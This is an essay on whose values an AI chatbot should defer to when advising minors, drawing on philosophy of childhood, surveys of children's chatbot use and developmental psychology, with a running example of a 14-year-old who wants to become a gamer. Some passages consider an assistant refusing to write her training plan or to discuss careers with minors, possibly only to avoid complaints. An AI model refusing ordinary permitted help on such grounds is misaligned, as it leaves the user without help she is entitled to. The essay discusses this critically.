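# Whose values should an AI follow when the user is a child?

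## What would it mean for an AI to defer to a child's values?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude give information and advice, and many of their users are minors (people under 18, unless a particular law sets another age). In the United States, two-thirds of children aged 9 to 17 have used a chatbot, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Many of the questions children ask have factual answers, but some depend on what makes a life go well, such as whether to give up the violin, how closely to keep the family's religion, or what to become. Advice on these questions has to start from somebody's values, and when a child is asking, it is unclear whose.

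Philosophers call a person's view of what makes a life worth living her conception of the good. She may hold it loosely. A woman who takes a worse job to stay near her sisters has one, even if she couldn't write it down. An AI defers to someone's values or decisions when it lets them determine what it does, even where the AI or its developer would judge otherwise. An assistant that helps only with the plans its developer likes does not defer to anyone, though most users might never notice.

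### Following each user's own view

Suppose a 40-year-old accountant tells an assistant that he wants to leave his firm and enter a monastery. A deferential assistant explains how orders admit novices, asks about his debts and pension, and corrects him if he has the admission rules wrong. It does not judge whether monastic life is better than accountancy, and it would treat a monk who wanted to become an accountant the same way. An assistant that defers in this way accepts a person's goals but can still argue about how to reach them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post on the company's written rules for model behaviour, describes this combination. Models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" while working to understand the user's goals and offering criticism.

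Deferring to someone's values also differs from granting their latest wish. A student who cares about finishing her degree may still ask, at two in the morning, for reasons to skip the exam. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to systems that learn only from people's choices, because choices reflect impulse, addiction, social pressure and passing fads as well as values. They want AI systems to distinguish values from these other influences, and they think developers can build such systems without imposing a single vision of how to flourish.

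The obvious alternative is for the assistant to promote one shared list of goods for everybody, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement. Nearly everyone would accept the items, but people disagree about how to rank them. The accountant, his wife and the abbot could all accept the same list and still disagree about what the accountant should do. A developer with a shared list would have to rank its items for millions of people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason to avoid that position. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage concerns instructions and society, not individual careers, but the reason seems to apply to careers too, perhaps more strongly, since a person's way of life is more nearly her own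 business.

The case for deferring to a child's values is stronger for an AI that talks with many children. A school careers adviser who favors safe professions misdirects a few pupils a year, and their parents can find another adviser. A popular chatbot with the same bias would steer far more children toward those professions.

Deferring to an adult's values also respects her autonomy, meaning her capacity to form, revise and act on her own values and her claim on others to respect her resulting choices. It avoids paternalism, which is overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. The policy isn't neutral, because it ranks running one's own life above some other goods, and a community that prizes obedience to elders could fairly object. No developer defers completely, either. OpenAI lets users change its defaults but not its hard rules, which include its extra safeguards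 for users under 18. Still, there are good reasons to defer to the values of adults.

### What the policy takes for granted

Deferring to a user's values means assuming that she has reasonably formed values, that they are her own, and that she has standing to act on them.

Formed values are stable enough, and based on enough experience, that following them means more than following a mood. A nine-year-old may want to be a vet on Tuesday and an astronaut by the weekend. A teenager may have worked toward an ambition for three years or only three weeks, and a chatbot will have trouble telling which. OpenAI acknowledges that, with users in general, the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation.

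It is harder to tell whether values are a person's own, because everybody's values come from somewhere. If a daughter loves chemistry because her father taught it to her, that interest can still be her own. Edelman and colleagues distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from a drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They add that choosing a career over relationships looks the same from outside whether the reason is ambition or other people's expectations. Children are more exposed to such pressure than most adults, because they depend on their parents for food and approval and care intensely what their friends think. The chatbot may itself be one of the influences. The test of reflection is also harder to apply to a 14-year-old, because it matters whether she reflects at 14 or at 30, and what she would endorse at 30 may depend on what she chose at 14.

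Standing is the entitlement to make a decision, and a person's psychology does not settle whether she has it. If an adult makes a foolish decision about her own career, her relatives may tell her so, but they have no right to stop her. A child can have thoughtful, settled values that are recognisably hers and still lack the authority to act on them, because other people decide where she lives, which school she attends and what the household spends. Standing also varies with the decision, so the same child may be entitled to choose her own friends and novels.

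A child can fail any one of these conditions and meet the others, and the sensible response depends on which one. If the child's values are unformed, the child needs time and experience. If they come from pressure, the child needs help thinking them over. If the child lacks only standing, the assistant may have no objection to the child's values, and the next step is to involve whoever has the authority. Adults can fail the conditions too, for example because of an addiction or a domineering spouse, but they are presumed to meet them unless there is a reason for doubt. Whether children should be presumed not to meet them is a question for theories of childhood agency.

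### One request and five replies

A 14-year-old asks a chatbot to help her drop science at school and train full time as a competitive gamer. Her parents run the family pharmacy and want her to qualify as a pharmacist and take it over. She is in no danger and proposes nothing cruel or dishonest, so rules about self-harm or crime do not decide the case. The chatbot would simply help an adult who wanted to leave a science course for professional gaming. In the girl's case, five parties could claim its deference: the girl as she is now, the adult she will become, her parents, the state and the developer.

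If the assistant defers to the girl as she is now, it drafts a training schedule, finds tournaments that admit players her age and helps her prepare the case she will make to her parents. It would still tell her how few aspiring players earn a living, since that bears on her own aim. It might also ask what draws her to the plan, because if she mostly wants to get away from her chemistry class, she would be giving up a lot to do it.

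Nobody can consult the adult she will become. At 25 she may be grateful for her science grades, or bitter that she spent her best competitive years on coursework. An assistant trying to serve that adult would look for a plan she could accept either way, such as keeping science, training hard in the evenings and holidays, entering some competitions, and looking at the results in a year. But if success in gaming requires full-time practice at 14, this compromise would rule it out.

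An assistant that defers to the parents gives advice about pharmacy. It explains which subjects a pharmacy degree requires, treats gaming as a hobby to fit around her studies, and sends the girl back to her parents to talk. A stricter version declines to write the training plan until they agree. The assistant also knows what the parents want only from what she has said. They may care less about the pharmacy than she thinks and more about her having a steady income.

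Most countries require a 14-year-old to be in some form of education, so an assistant following the state's rules would explain that she can't leave school to play games, or can do so only with an approved alternative. It would also find out whether her school lets pupils drop science. Once she meets the education requirement, the state has little reason to prefer pharmacists to gamers, so the assistant would leave the choice of career alone.

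Developers claim authority over these conversations, though they may seem an odd choice, since deference to users was supposed to keep them from judging how people should live. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Anthropic, which makes Claude, treats the constitution it wrote for the model as the "final authority" on how Claude should be and behave. In the gamer's case, a developer that followed its own judgement might have the AI give the advantages and drawbacks of each path and suggest seeing a school counsellor, but not offer a training plan. That could be good advice, but a company that mainly wanted to avoid a complaint from the parents might choose the same response, and the girl would have no way to tell the difference.

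The five will sometimes agree. For example, all of them could probably accept a summer of serious training before she gives anything up. When they disagree, the assistant can't avoid choosing between them by staying out of it. If it answers her as it would answer anyone, it defers to the child as she is now. If it tells her to ask her parents, it defers to them. If it refuses to discuss career plans with minors, it leaves in place the arrangements her school and parents have made. Even if it only lists options, it has to put them in some order, and someone at the company decided which ones to include.

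Legislators can set the default as well. Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026) describes a state law, signed on 28 October 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, that makes companies block certain chatbot features for everyone under 18, including features that build emotional dependency. The block also applies to anyone whose age the company has not verified, including adults. The law does not address the choice between gaming and pharmacy, but it shows a state setting terms for a conversation before it begins.

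### How many minors ask, and about what

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, found that 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 interact with AI. This is the most widely circulated figure, and it is correct but broad, because the survey's definition of AI included image generators, writing assistants and the automatic summaries at the top of search results. 75% of children interacted with those summaries, the most common form, and 67% with chatbots. Chatbot use rose with age, from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17.

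Other surveys from 2026 give lower totals, partly because they asked different questions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents, put chatbot use at 64%. EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network, found that 72% of children had used generative AI for at least one of eight purposes in the past month. Its full comparative study (EU Kids Online, 2026) found that about two-thirds regularly used AI tools. In Britain, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, gave a figure of 56%.

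| Survey | Place and fieldwork | Ages | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US, March 2026 | 9–17 | Any AI, including search summaries | 86% |
| Common Sense Media | US, March 2026 | 9–17 | Has used a chatbot | 67% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, September–October 2025 | 13–17 | Uses chatbots | 64% |
| EU Kids Online, first report | 17 European countries, 2025 | 9–16 | Generative AI in the past month | 72% |
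| EU Kids Online, full study | 19 European countries, April 2025–April 2026 | 10–16 | Regular use of AI tools | About two-thirds |
| Ofcom | UK, published May 2026 | 8–17 | Uses AI | 56% |

National figures range from 40% in Ireland to 94% in Austria. EU Kids Online also records every Czech child in the sample as a user, at every age, which looks like a quirk of the data. Excluding Czechia would lower the European average by only about two points.

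Most of this use is mundane. Of all the teenagers surveyed by McClain and colleagues, 57% had used chatbots to find information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Ofcom found that 11% of British children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user over time, are made for this kind of use, but general-purpose assistants can be used this way too.

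The gamer's request is of a different kind, and a common one. Common Sense Media found that 49% of children who use AI had asked it for advice on decisions about their future or goals, including 54% of those aged 13 to 15 and 64% of those aged 16 and 17. That is roughly four in ten of all the children surveyed, including those who don't use AI. However, only 15% of AI users sought such advice at least weekly. Asked whom they would turn to first about a decision on their future, 75% of children chose a trusted adult, 14% a friend and 5% a chatbot. It is therefore ordinary for a 14-year-old to bring her career plans to a chatbot, and she has probably talked to somebody else already or plans to.

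Teenagers may have underreported personal matters in these answers. Ipsos recruited the teenagers for McClain and colleagues through their parents, and SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) describes the same recruitment method for the Common Sense survey. A child who has not told her parents what she asks a chatbot might not disclose it in a survey she received through them. Parents do seem to be unaware of some chatbot use. McClain and colleagues found that only about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. A parent who does not know about a conversation cannot steer it, so in those homes any deference to the parents' values would have to come from the chatbot's settings or from what the child chooses to report.

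## Why might a child's present values lack the authority of an adult's?

Most parents would make a ten-year-old go to bed on time, but none would make an adult neighbour do so, even one who plainly needed the sleep. The law draws a similar line at the age of majority, which the legal scholar Clare Ryan describes as a boundary between a legal regime of dependency and parental control and one of autonomy. It is surprisingly hard to say what justifies the difference. An AI developer also needs a justification if it defers to adults' values but not to a 14-year-old's.

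### Immature reason

John Locke and John Stuart Mill both argued for individual liberty but exempted children. In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke wrote that "we are born free, as we are born rational", meaning that we gain both freedom and reason as we grow up. He thought a person is ready for freedom when she can recognise other people's rights and her duties to them. In *On Becoming an Adult* (2013), Andrew Franklin-Hall takes Locke's line as the model of what he calls the Standard View, that age matters only because reason tends to come with it.

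Mill's reasons in *On Liberty* (1859) are more practical. An adult knows her own feelings and circumstances better than any official does, so an official who interferes for her good will usually get it wrong. She also benefits from practice in deciding for herself. Children know less about the world and about themselves, so they stand to gain from direction. But Samantha Godwin points out in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* (2020) that Mill would protect children from their own actions without doing the same for adults who are no better at governing themselves. A child's incompetence is not obviously a reason to deny her liberty unless liberty depends on competence, in which case incompetent adults should lose some of theirs too.

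The child liberationists, who wrote mostly in the 1970s, concluded that children's weaker reasoning does not make their values less authoritative. John Holt, an American teacher, argued in *Escape from Childhood* (1974) that adult rights should be open to any young person who wants to use them. The philosopher Howard Cohen accepted that children reason less well than adults, though he replied that people can rely on the expertise of others. Adults hire lawyers and accountants, and children could have agents who advise them from an early age without being able to force them to follow the advice. When Cohen proposed this in 1980, it would have required many adult advisers, but a chatbot could now do much of the work.

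Richard Farson, another liberationist, doubted that anyone knows how competent children are. He argued that nobody can find out what children would do with control over their own lives while they have none. In his dissertation, *Origins and Departures*, Andrew Hall (2011), who later published as Franklin-Hall, compares this with Mill's argument that nobody could know women's nature while seeing them only in subjection to men. Farson's point has some force for 15-year-olds, who may act irresponsibly partly because nobody gives them responsibility, but much less for three-year-olds.

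### A voice that does not yet count as hers

The philosopher Tamar Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), tries to justify adult authority to someone who shares Cohen's principles. Under those principles, respect for a person cannot depend on approving of her choices, so others may offer her a benefit but may not impose it. Evidence that children often choose badly does not persuade someone who believes this, because adults choose badly too and keep the right to do so.

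Schapiro instead argues that the choice was never really the person's own. Suppose a woman in a severe depression decides to quit a job she normally enjoys. To stop her, a friend tricks her into his car and drives her somewhere that usually cheers her up. He might defend this by saying that she isn't herself, and that the illness has taken over the part of her that decides. This defence doesn't depend on the decision being bad. If she were well and quit for silly reasons, he could still argue with her, but it would be wrong to deceive her.

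Schapiro distinguishes producing an action from authoring it. Someone produces an action when her own beliefs and desires cause it. She authors it when she accepts it as her own and lets others hold her responsible for it. An executive who takes responsibility for an employee's blunder authors an action she did not produce. Schapiro thinks children produce actions that they cannot yet fully author.

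Her explanation comes from Immanuel Kant. Animals act on instinct, but human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. To answer, they need a standard of their own. An adult has a settled standard, though it may be foolish or selfish. She uses it to rank her desires, and her choices express it. A child is still constructing hers, so when she wants two incompatible things, there may be no fact yet about which of them she, as a whole person, prefers.

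Schapiro's earlier paper, *What Is a Child?* (1999), argues that children develop this standpoint partly through play. On this account, children try on different selves and so learn what it is like to speak in a voice of their own. Teenagers do something similar in earnest when they identify, intensely but provisionally, with a celebrity, a political movement or a group of friends. PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, summarises the paper in a short post.

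In the meantime, adults should listen to a child but need not do as she says. Schapiro gives the example of a father who lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas. If she picks a thin pair on a cold night, he explains why they won't keep her warm, and if she still refuses to change her mind, he insists on a warmer pair. His wife could fairly object if he treated her the same way.

If a child cannot yet govern herself, rule by adults is in itself no better than rule by her impulses, since neither is self-government. Schapiro concludes that adults have to earn their authority. They must protect the child's interests and help her learn to govern herself, so a kind parent who keeps a teenager helpless falls short. As far as possible, they must also justify their restrictions by principles that the child could one day accept as her own.

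### Choosing badly, or not yet choosing for herself

Schapiro's main complaint about other writers on childhood is that they confuse the claim that children make bad choices with the claim that children's choices are not yet fully theirs. In deciding what an AI should defer to, it helps to narrow the first claim to choices that are bad by the child's own values, since a deferential assistant isn't supposed to apply anyone else's values.

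Consider again the 14-year-old who wants to drop science and train full time as a gamer. Suppose she has wanted this for three years, has given up other things for it, and can explain what she loves about competing. But she believes that most people who train full time end up with a salary, and it hasn't occurred to her that a wrist injury at 17 would leave her with no qualifications. These mistakes undermine her plan but give no reason to discount her values. An assistant should correct her beliefs and help her make a better plan, perhaps one that keeps a route back into school, just as it would for an adult. Even Mill thought that a passer-by could grab a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river.

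Suppose instead that she knows the odds and has a sensible plan, but has wanted to be a gamer for only three weeks, since her best friend joined a team. More statistics won't help her. Nobody knows yet whether the ambition will become her own, and she can find out only by trying it. The assistant should help her enter a tournament or two in the holidays and ask her afterwards what she enjoyed. It should be slower to help with steps that are hard to reverse, such as dropping science.

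If the assistant mistakes unformed values for a bad choice, it may write her an excellent plan for reaching a goal she has only picked up from other people. If it mistakes a bad choice for unformed values, it tells a committed player that she may well grow out of it, which insults her and doesn't correct her mistake about the salaries.

A choice can also be sensible without being the child's own. If the girl said she wanted to be a pharmacist because her father expected it, her plan would be prudent, but the ambition might be no more hers than the three-week enthusiasm for gaming. Few adults would think to ask her whether it was her own. If an assistant asks where an ambition came from only when it thinks the ambition is unwise, it is judging whether the ambition is wise, even if it claims to be checking whether it is authentic.

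In practice, adults mostly worry that children will make bad choices. When they decide whether a teenager may drive, they consider whether she will crash, not whether the crash would truly be her own act. Schapiro answers that adults may hold authority over children because children cannot yet fully author their actions, and that the likelihood of bad choices guides how adults use that authority. This revised her view in *What Is a Child?*, where she had suggested that children acquire authority over one area of life after another. The earlier view seems more accurate for teenagers, since the same girl may have settled views about her friends and none about her career.

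### Adults who fail the test

Godwin objects that appeals to missing capacities cannot support a rule about age. In her main example, a 12-year-old and a 42-year-old arrive at a hospital with identical foot infections. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance if a surgeon amputates the foot. Both understand the figures, what death means and how well people live with a prosthetic foot, and both would rather accept the greater risk of death and keep the foot. The physician calls both choices poor but regards only the adult's as binding. If the child asks why, the physician can't answer that adults choose better, because this adult made the same choice.

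Adults have more of the relevant capacities on average, as Godwin accepts, so intervention is justified more often for children. But this average difference doesn't explain why the standard should differ when a particular adult and a particular child lack the same capacity, which is when the question of paternalism usually comes up.

She thinks Schapiro's account has the same problem. If people must be free of instinct and live by principles they have worked out for themselves, few adults qualify, and psychologists' studies of moral reasoning support this. If they only have to put their impulses in some order, all but the youngest children qualify. Someone who does philosophy with children reports in PLATO's post that children are often clear and consistent about the principles behind their choices, and doubts that all adults are.

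Schapiro could reply that she is defending a general practice, which can be sound without fitting every case. That would help if adulthood and a settled standpoint nearly always went together, but among older teenagers they don't seem to. Godwin's objection is therefore strongest for the age group most likely to ask a chatbot about careers. Godwin does not rule out intervention by adults, but she wants the same reasons to count at every age, and she thinks people underrate how humiliating coercion is for children.

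### A fixed age and a stage of life

One administrative reply is that institutions need rules that are easy to apply, and testing everyone's capacities would be slow, unreliable and open to abuse, so they use age as a rough substitute. Godwin answers that governments already test people individually before letting them drive, and that the physician in her example knows far more about the patient than his age. Franklin-Hall adds that liberals would not restrict basic freedoms by race, sex or class because of a weak correlation, and that parents don't need a substitute because they know their own children.

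A chatbot company both sets general rules and deals with individuals. When it sets defaults for millions of accounts, it resembles a licensing office, and the administrative argument for going by age is reasonable. During a long conversation, the assistant may learn how many years the girl has trained and whether she understands the odds, and her age then adds less information. She could be making these details up, as an adult could.

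Franklin-Hall's own reply is that a person's stage of life matters in itself, not as a sign of some capacity that children lack. He says that respecting someone's autonomy chiefly means respecting her authority to shape her life as a whole, which he calls life authorship. A man who has chosen his family and career is running his own life even if advertisers manipulate him and he can't give up coffee. Restrictions in the middle of someone's life interrupt projects she has built it around, while restrictions at the beginning postpone her choices. If everyone knows that she will take charge in a few years, these early restrictions don't deny that the life is hers. A parent can therefore be stricter with a 16-year-old than with a 22-year-old while admitting that the 16-year-old is more mature.

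This account also explains why adults may educate teenagers to a higher standard than they demand of one another. A liberal society requires very little competence of adults before letting them run their own lives, and most teenagers are that competent long before they finish their education. Franklin-Hall argues that if authority over teenagers ended at that point, parents and schools would have to abandon most of what they hope to teach.

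He applies the argument to a case very close to the gamer's: careers such as professional sport and music that must begin before adulthood, so that a delay may rule them out. He thinks adults may stop a teenager from imprudently leaving school for such a career, provided that she reaches adulthood with an adequate range of other options and the restriction is likely to benefit her. If she would do best by deciding for herself, even by learning from a mistake, he sees no case for overruling her. He also exempts matters of conscience and would treat a competent teenager with a short life expectancy as an adult sooner.

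On this view, the girl's values may be fully formed and her own without yet settling the matter. That seems right about school, a temporary restriction that nearly everyone shares, but less convincing where the loss is permanent. Franklin-Hall also relies on the claim that teenagers rarely find sincere and sensible restrictions demeaning, while Godwin says children often resent being treated as children. Neither offers much evidence about how teenagers feel.

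Franklin-Hall accepts that the boundary of adulthood is largely conventional, and that a society whose economy demands long schooling may set it later. On this view, childhood is partly a social status that other people assign. Francis Schrag, in *The Child in the Moral Order* (1977), describes an imaginary people, the Namuh, who are divided into two classes. The Tluda are on average strong and knowledgeable, the Dlihc are mostly weak and ignorant, and the Tluda protect and provide for the Dlihc of their own households. The names are "adult" and "child" spelled backwards. Described without the familiar words, the arrangement resembles a caste system. There can still be good reasons for a convention, but the people who benefit from it should be able to give them.

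### Who may steer a child

Mark Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, thinks the justification for steering a child lies in her relationship with the person doing it. A grandmother may bribe a child to finish her vegetables, but a stranger at the next table may not. If the child's immaturity were the whole explanation, both would be allowed to, unless some further rule forbade the stranger.

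Schroeder agrees with Schapiro that paternalism is wrong when it interferes with someone's acting from her own self, but he thinks even young children have a self to act from. His four-year-old son can choose a toy perfectly well, but in a house with thousands of toys he often wants whichever one his sister is holding. On those occasions he is acting from jealousy and not from his own self, so guiding him to another toy does not override a choice of his own.

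Parents may go further, because they help to form the self that a child's later choices will express. When Schroeder's seven-year-old daughter suggested writing a book together, he expected her to forget about it. He kept her at it with some pressure and the reward of a later bedtime, and eventually the ambition became her own and she was the one pressing him. He thinks parents can do this because they have "committed, forward-looking, relationships of influence" with their children, meaning that they shape the child, expect to keep doing so for years, and have committed themselves to it. Teachers and coaches may have such a relationship to a lesser degree, and parents' authority shrinks as their influence does.

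Schroeder admits that this is a kind of bet. Earl Woods started his son Tiger on golf before the age of two and pushed him to practise for years. If Tiger came to take pride in that training, his father may have helped make it truly his own. Many other fathers may have tried the same thing and failed. Another worry is that successful shaping could excuse almost anything, since parents can also raise a daughter to be content with a subordinate place. Schroeder agrees that this would be wrong, but he has to explain why without appealing to interference with her autonomy.

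Schroeder does not discuss chatbots, so applying his account to them is an inference. But he says that companies and other groups can act paternalistically, and that they can do so through persuasion and rewards as well as force. Godwin's definition, by contrast, covers only force and coercion, so it excludes a chatbot's refusal to write a training plan. A chatbot may well influence a 14-year-old, and companies design companion chatbots to keep influencing their users. But influence is only part of what Schroeder requires for authority over her choices. The company can retire the model or close her account, and it has made no commitment to be part of her life at 25. If his account is right, a chatbot has little authority of its own to steer her toward or away from gaming for her own good.

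An AI might get some authority over a child from her parents. Schroeder allows that parents who sign a child up for a swimming team tacitly let the coach push her through a workout, and parents who set up a chatbot account for her may be doing something similar. But parents who don't know she uses a chatbot haven't delegated any authority to it.

A chatbot without this authority can still inform and question her, since that leaves the decision with her and the adults who know her. But its own view of what she should become does not justify withholding ordinary help. This is harder to accept when no adult takes an interest in her, because she may then need guidance more than most. Even so, the absence of such an adult does not give a chatbot the right to steer her. Schroeder notes that some legal parents have no committed relationship with their children, and his account gives those parents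 no special authority either.

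## At what age can young people decide for themselves?

The philosophers disagree about how much a young person's capacities should count, but psychologists can measure when those capacities develop. They have done so mostly to help courts and hospitals decide whether a minor can be held responsible for a crime or consent to treatment. Some experiments test whether a young person understands a choice and can reason about it. Others test whether she can restrain herself when she is excited or her friends are watching. A smaller number of studies follow teenagers for several years to see how much their values change.

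### Treatment decisions at 9 and 14

Weithorn and Campbell gave 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21 hypothetical medical decisions to make and judged their answers by four legal standards of competence (*The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, 1982). The easier standards require only a reasonable preference, while the harder ones require understanding the information and reasoning from it. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding and reasoning, but their preferences were as reasonable as those of the older groups.

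The result for the 9-year-olds shows that a child can pick the sensible treatment without following the reasons for it, perhaps because she can tell which answer a doctor would like. An assistant that judged competence by whether a request sounded sensible would treat these children as competent. It would have to ask for their reasons to find out whether they understood the choice.

The famous result for the 14-year-olds rests on about 24 people at each age, and a study that small can easily miss a moderate difference. Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) listed this experiment among the early research on children's capacities and called that research as a whole a "fragile" foundation. The participants were also given the relevant facts and had nothing at stake. A 14-year-old who wants to leave science for professional gaming has to find out the odds herself or rely on a chatbot for them.

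### Calm and heated decisions

In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues later tested a much larger sample of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, reached adult levels at around 16. Psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself when something is emotional, exciting or risky, reached adult levels only after 18. The sites Steinberg lists in a presentation of the results include Shanghai, Delhi, Medellín, Amman and Maseno in Kenya, so the findings are not just about American teenagers.

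The tasks help explain these terms. Icenogle and colleagues drew on a project that used a short intelligence test and the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people rearrange balls on pegs and do better if they plan before moving. Participants also chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, played a driving game in which they could brake or run a changing light, and answered a questionnaire about resisting pressure from friends. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, a review of this research, thrill-seeking fell as people entered adulthood, while impulse control, concern for the future and resistance to peers increased.

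An earlier study by Laurence Steinberg, with more than 900 participants, found the same gap. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that cognitive scores rose between ages 11 and 16 and then stopped improving. On the psychosocial measures, 16- and 17-year-olds were less mature than people aged 22 and over, and even 18- to 21-year-olds were less mature than people aged 26 and over. If an AI deferred only to people who had finished maturing psychosocially, it would not defer to many university students.

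Steinberg, who was mainly interested in crime, pointed out that a 16-year-old in a volatile situation usually has no time to talk to an adult who might calm things down. A career decision leaves plenty of time, so the gamer can look up the figures, ask a teacher and think about it for a month. Her choice therefore seems to belong with the calm decisions, in which teenagers approach adult ability sooner.

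But she might be upset or under pressure when she opens the chatbot, perhaps straight after a shouting match with her father or while her teammates urge her to tell the school tonight. Her plan is the same as when she was calm, but she may be less able to judge it. An assistant could help her think it through and suggest waiting until morning before she sends anything to the school. It can do this without judging whether gaming is worthwhile, and a friend would give the same advice to an adult about to resign in a rage.

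The evidence on heated decisions is weaker than it sounds. The questionnaire about peer pressure relied on people's descriptions of themselves, and the games didn't put anyone's job or friendships at risk. Icenogle and colleagues write only that young adults "may" decide immaturely in emotionally arousing situations. They also tested different people at each age, so the 15-year-olds and 25-year-olds differ in when they grew up as well as in age.

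### When improvement stops

Even the calm abilities may mature a little later than age 16. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) studied executive function, the abilities people use to keep a goal in mind and act on it. The study combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 17 tasks. In one task, a light appears on one side of a screen and the participant has to suppress the reflex to look at it and look to the other side instead. Other tasks tested working memory, planning and sustained attention.

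Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and more slowly until 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. Accuracy rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year between 10 and 15, but by only 0.02 a year between 18 and 20. On average, more than 95% of the improvement in accuracy between 8 and 35 came before 18. This probably doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 16 by much, because the gains after 15 are small and a study with more people and more tasks is better at detecting them.

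Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues chose emotionally neutral tasks, so their results are weak evidence about self-control in an argument. They also found that a single general ability accounted for most of the improvement with age. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, published in December 2025, complicates that finding. It followed Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18 and found three separate abilities from 11 until about 15: suppressing a response, switching between tasks and updating memory. After that, the first two merged. If this is right, a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old might earn the same score in different ways.

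These are all ages at which average ability stops rising, but people may be able to decide well enough before then. A 14-year-old with a slightly worse memory than an adult may still remember everything she needs to compare two sets of school subjects. Weithorn and Campbell's study is more useful here, despite its small sample, because they examined whether people understood a particular decision. That may be why they found competence at 14, while the studies of general ability give later ages.

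### Whether teenagers' values last

A girl could reason well about becoming a gamer and still lose interest within a year. Psychologists often test whether values last by using a list of ten developed by Shalom Schwartz, which includes self-direction, achievement, security, tradition and benevolence. Teenagers read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them. Younger children choose among pictures or short animations.

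Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, used a finer version of the list to survey 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, four times between the ages of 15 and 18. The correlation between a student's value profiles at different times averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean no change in the pattern. Some of that similarity arises because most people rank values in roughly the same order. The average fell to 0.45 when Vecchione and colleagues looked only at how each student differed from the rest. Most students kept a consistent order of priorities, but some changed much more than others.

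Younger teenagers' values are also fairly stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* (2020) reports that only a small proportion of participants changed their priorities markedly over two years. In *Value development during adolescence*, Daniel and Benish-Weisman (2018) surveyed 520 Jewish and Arab adolescents in Israel four times, a year apart, starting when they were nearly 14. On average, they came to care more about power and less about tradition. Their positions relative to one another also became more stable as they got older, so a survey at 16 better predicted their values a year later than a survey at 14 did.

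Some children's values may be more likely to change than others'. Schwartz arranged his values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Someone who cares a lot about independence, for example, usually cares less about conformity. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) examined 7,126 children and adolescents from six countries and found that those whose answers fitted this pattern poorly tended to change their values more afterwards. The average correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how they measured fit and change. A child who answers carelessly will look both incoherent and changeable, so inattention could explain part of the result. Even if it doesn't, the correlation is too weak for an assistant to predict whether a particular child's values will change.

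These studies also measure values, which are more abstract than ambitions. A girl who wants to be a gamer at 14 and a barrister at 18 may rank achievement and independence highly at both ages. Her values would look stable in the data even though she had abandoned her plan. This is another reason for an assistant to ask what draws her to gaming. If she loves competing, or wants a career her parents didn't choose for her, that preference may well outlast her interest in the game, and she could pursue it in several ways.

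### Adults expect to stay the same

Holding changing values against teenagers would be unfair without checking how adults compare. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used long-running German surveys, including a representative one with 19,566 participants, and found that values kept changing until about age 40, though more slowly than earlier in life. As people aged, they cared more about other people and about order and tradition, and less about success and power.

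Adults also seem poor at anticipating how much their values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten values. In one condition, participants answered as they would have done ten years earlier, and in the other, as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds expected by 40 with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since 30. People expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was larger among younger adults, but it persisted in people over 50.

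Jarrett (*The "end of history illusion" illusion*, 2013) objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had relied on people's memories instead of measuring actual change. This is a fair criticism of their study of values, but they did check their personality results against a separate survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The two tests correlated at 0.52, where a higher correlation means less change. Participants who recalled their past personalities implied almost the same amount of change (0.51), while those who predicted their future ones implied less (0.65). So for personality, at least, the mistake seems to lie mostly in the predictions.

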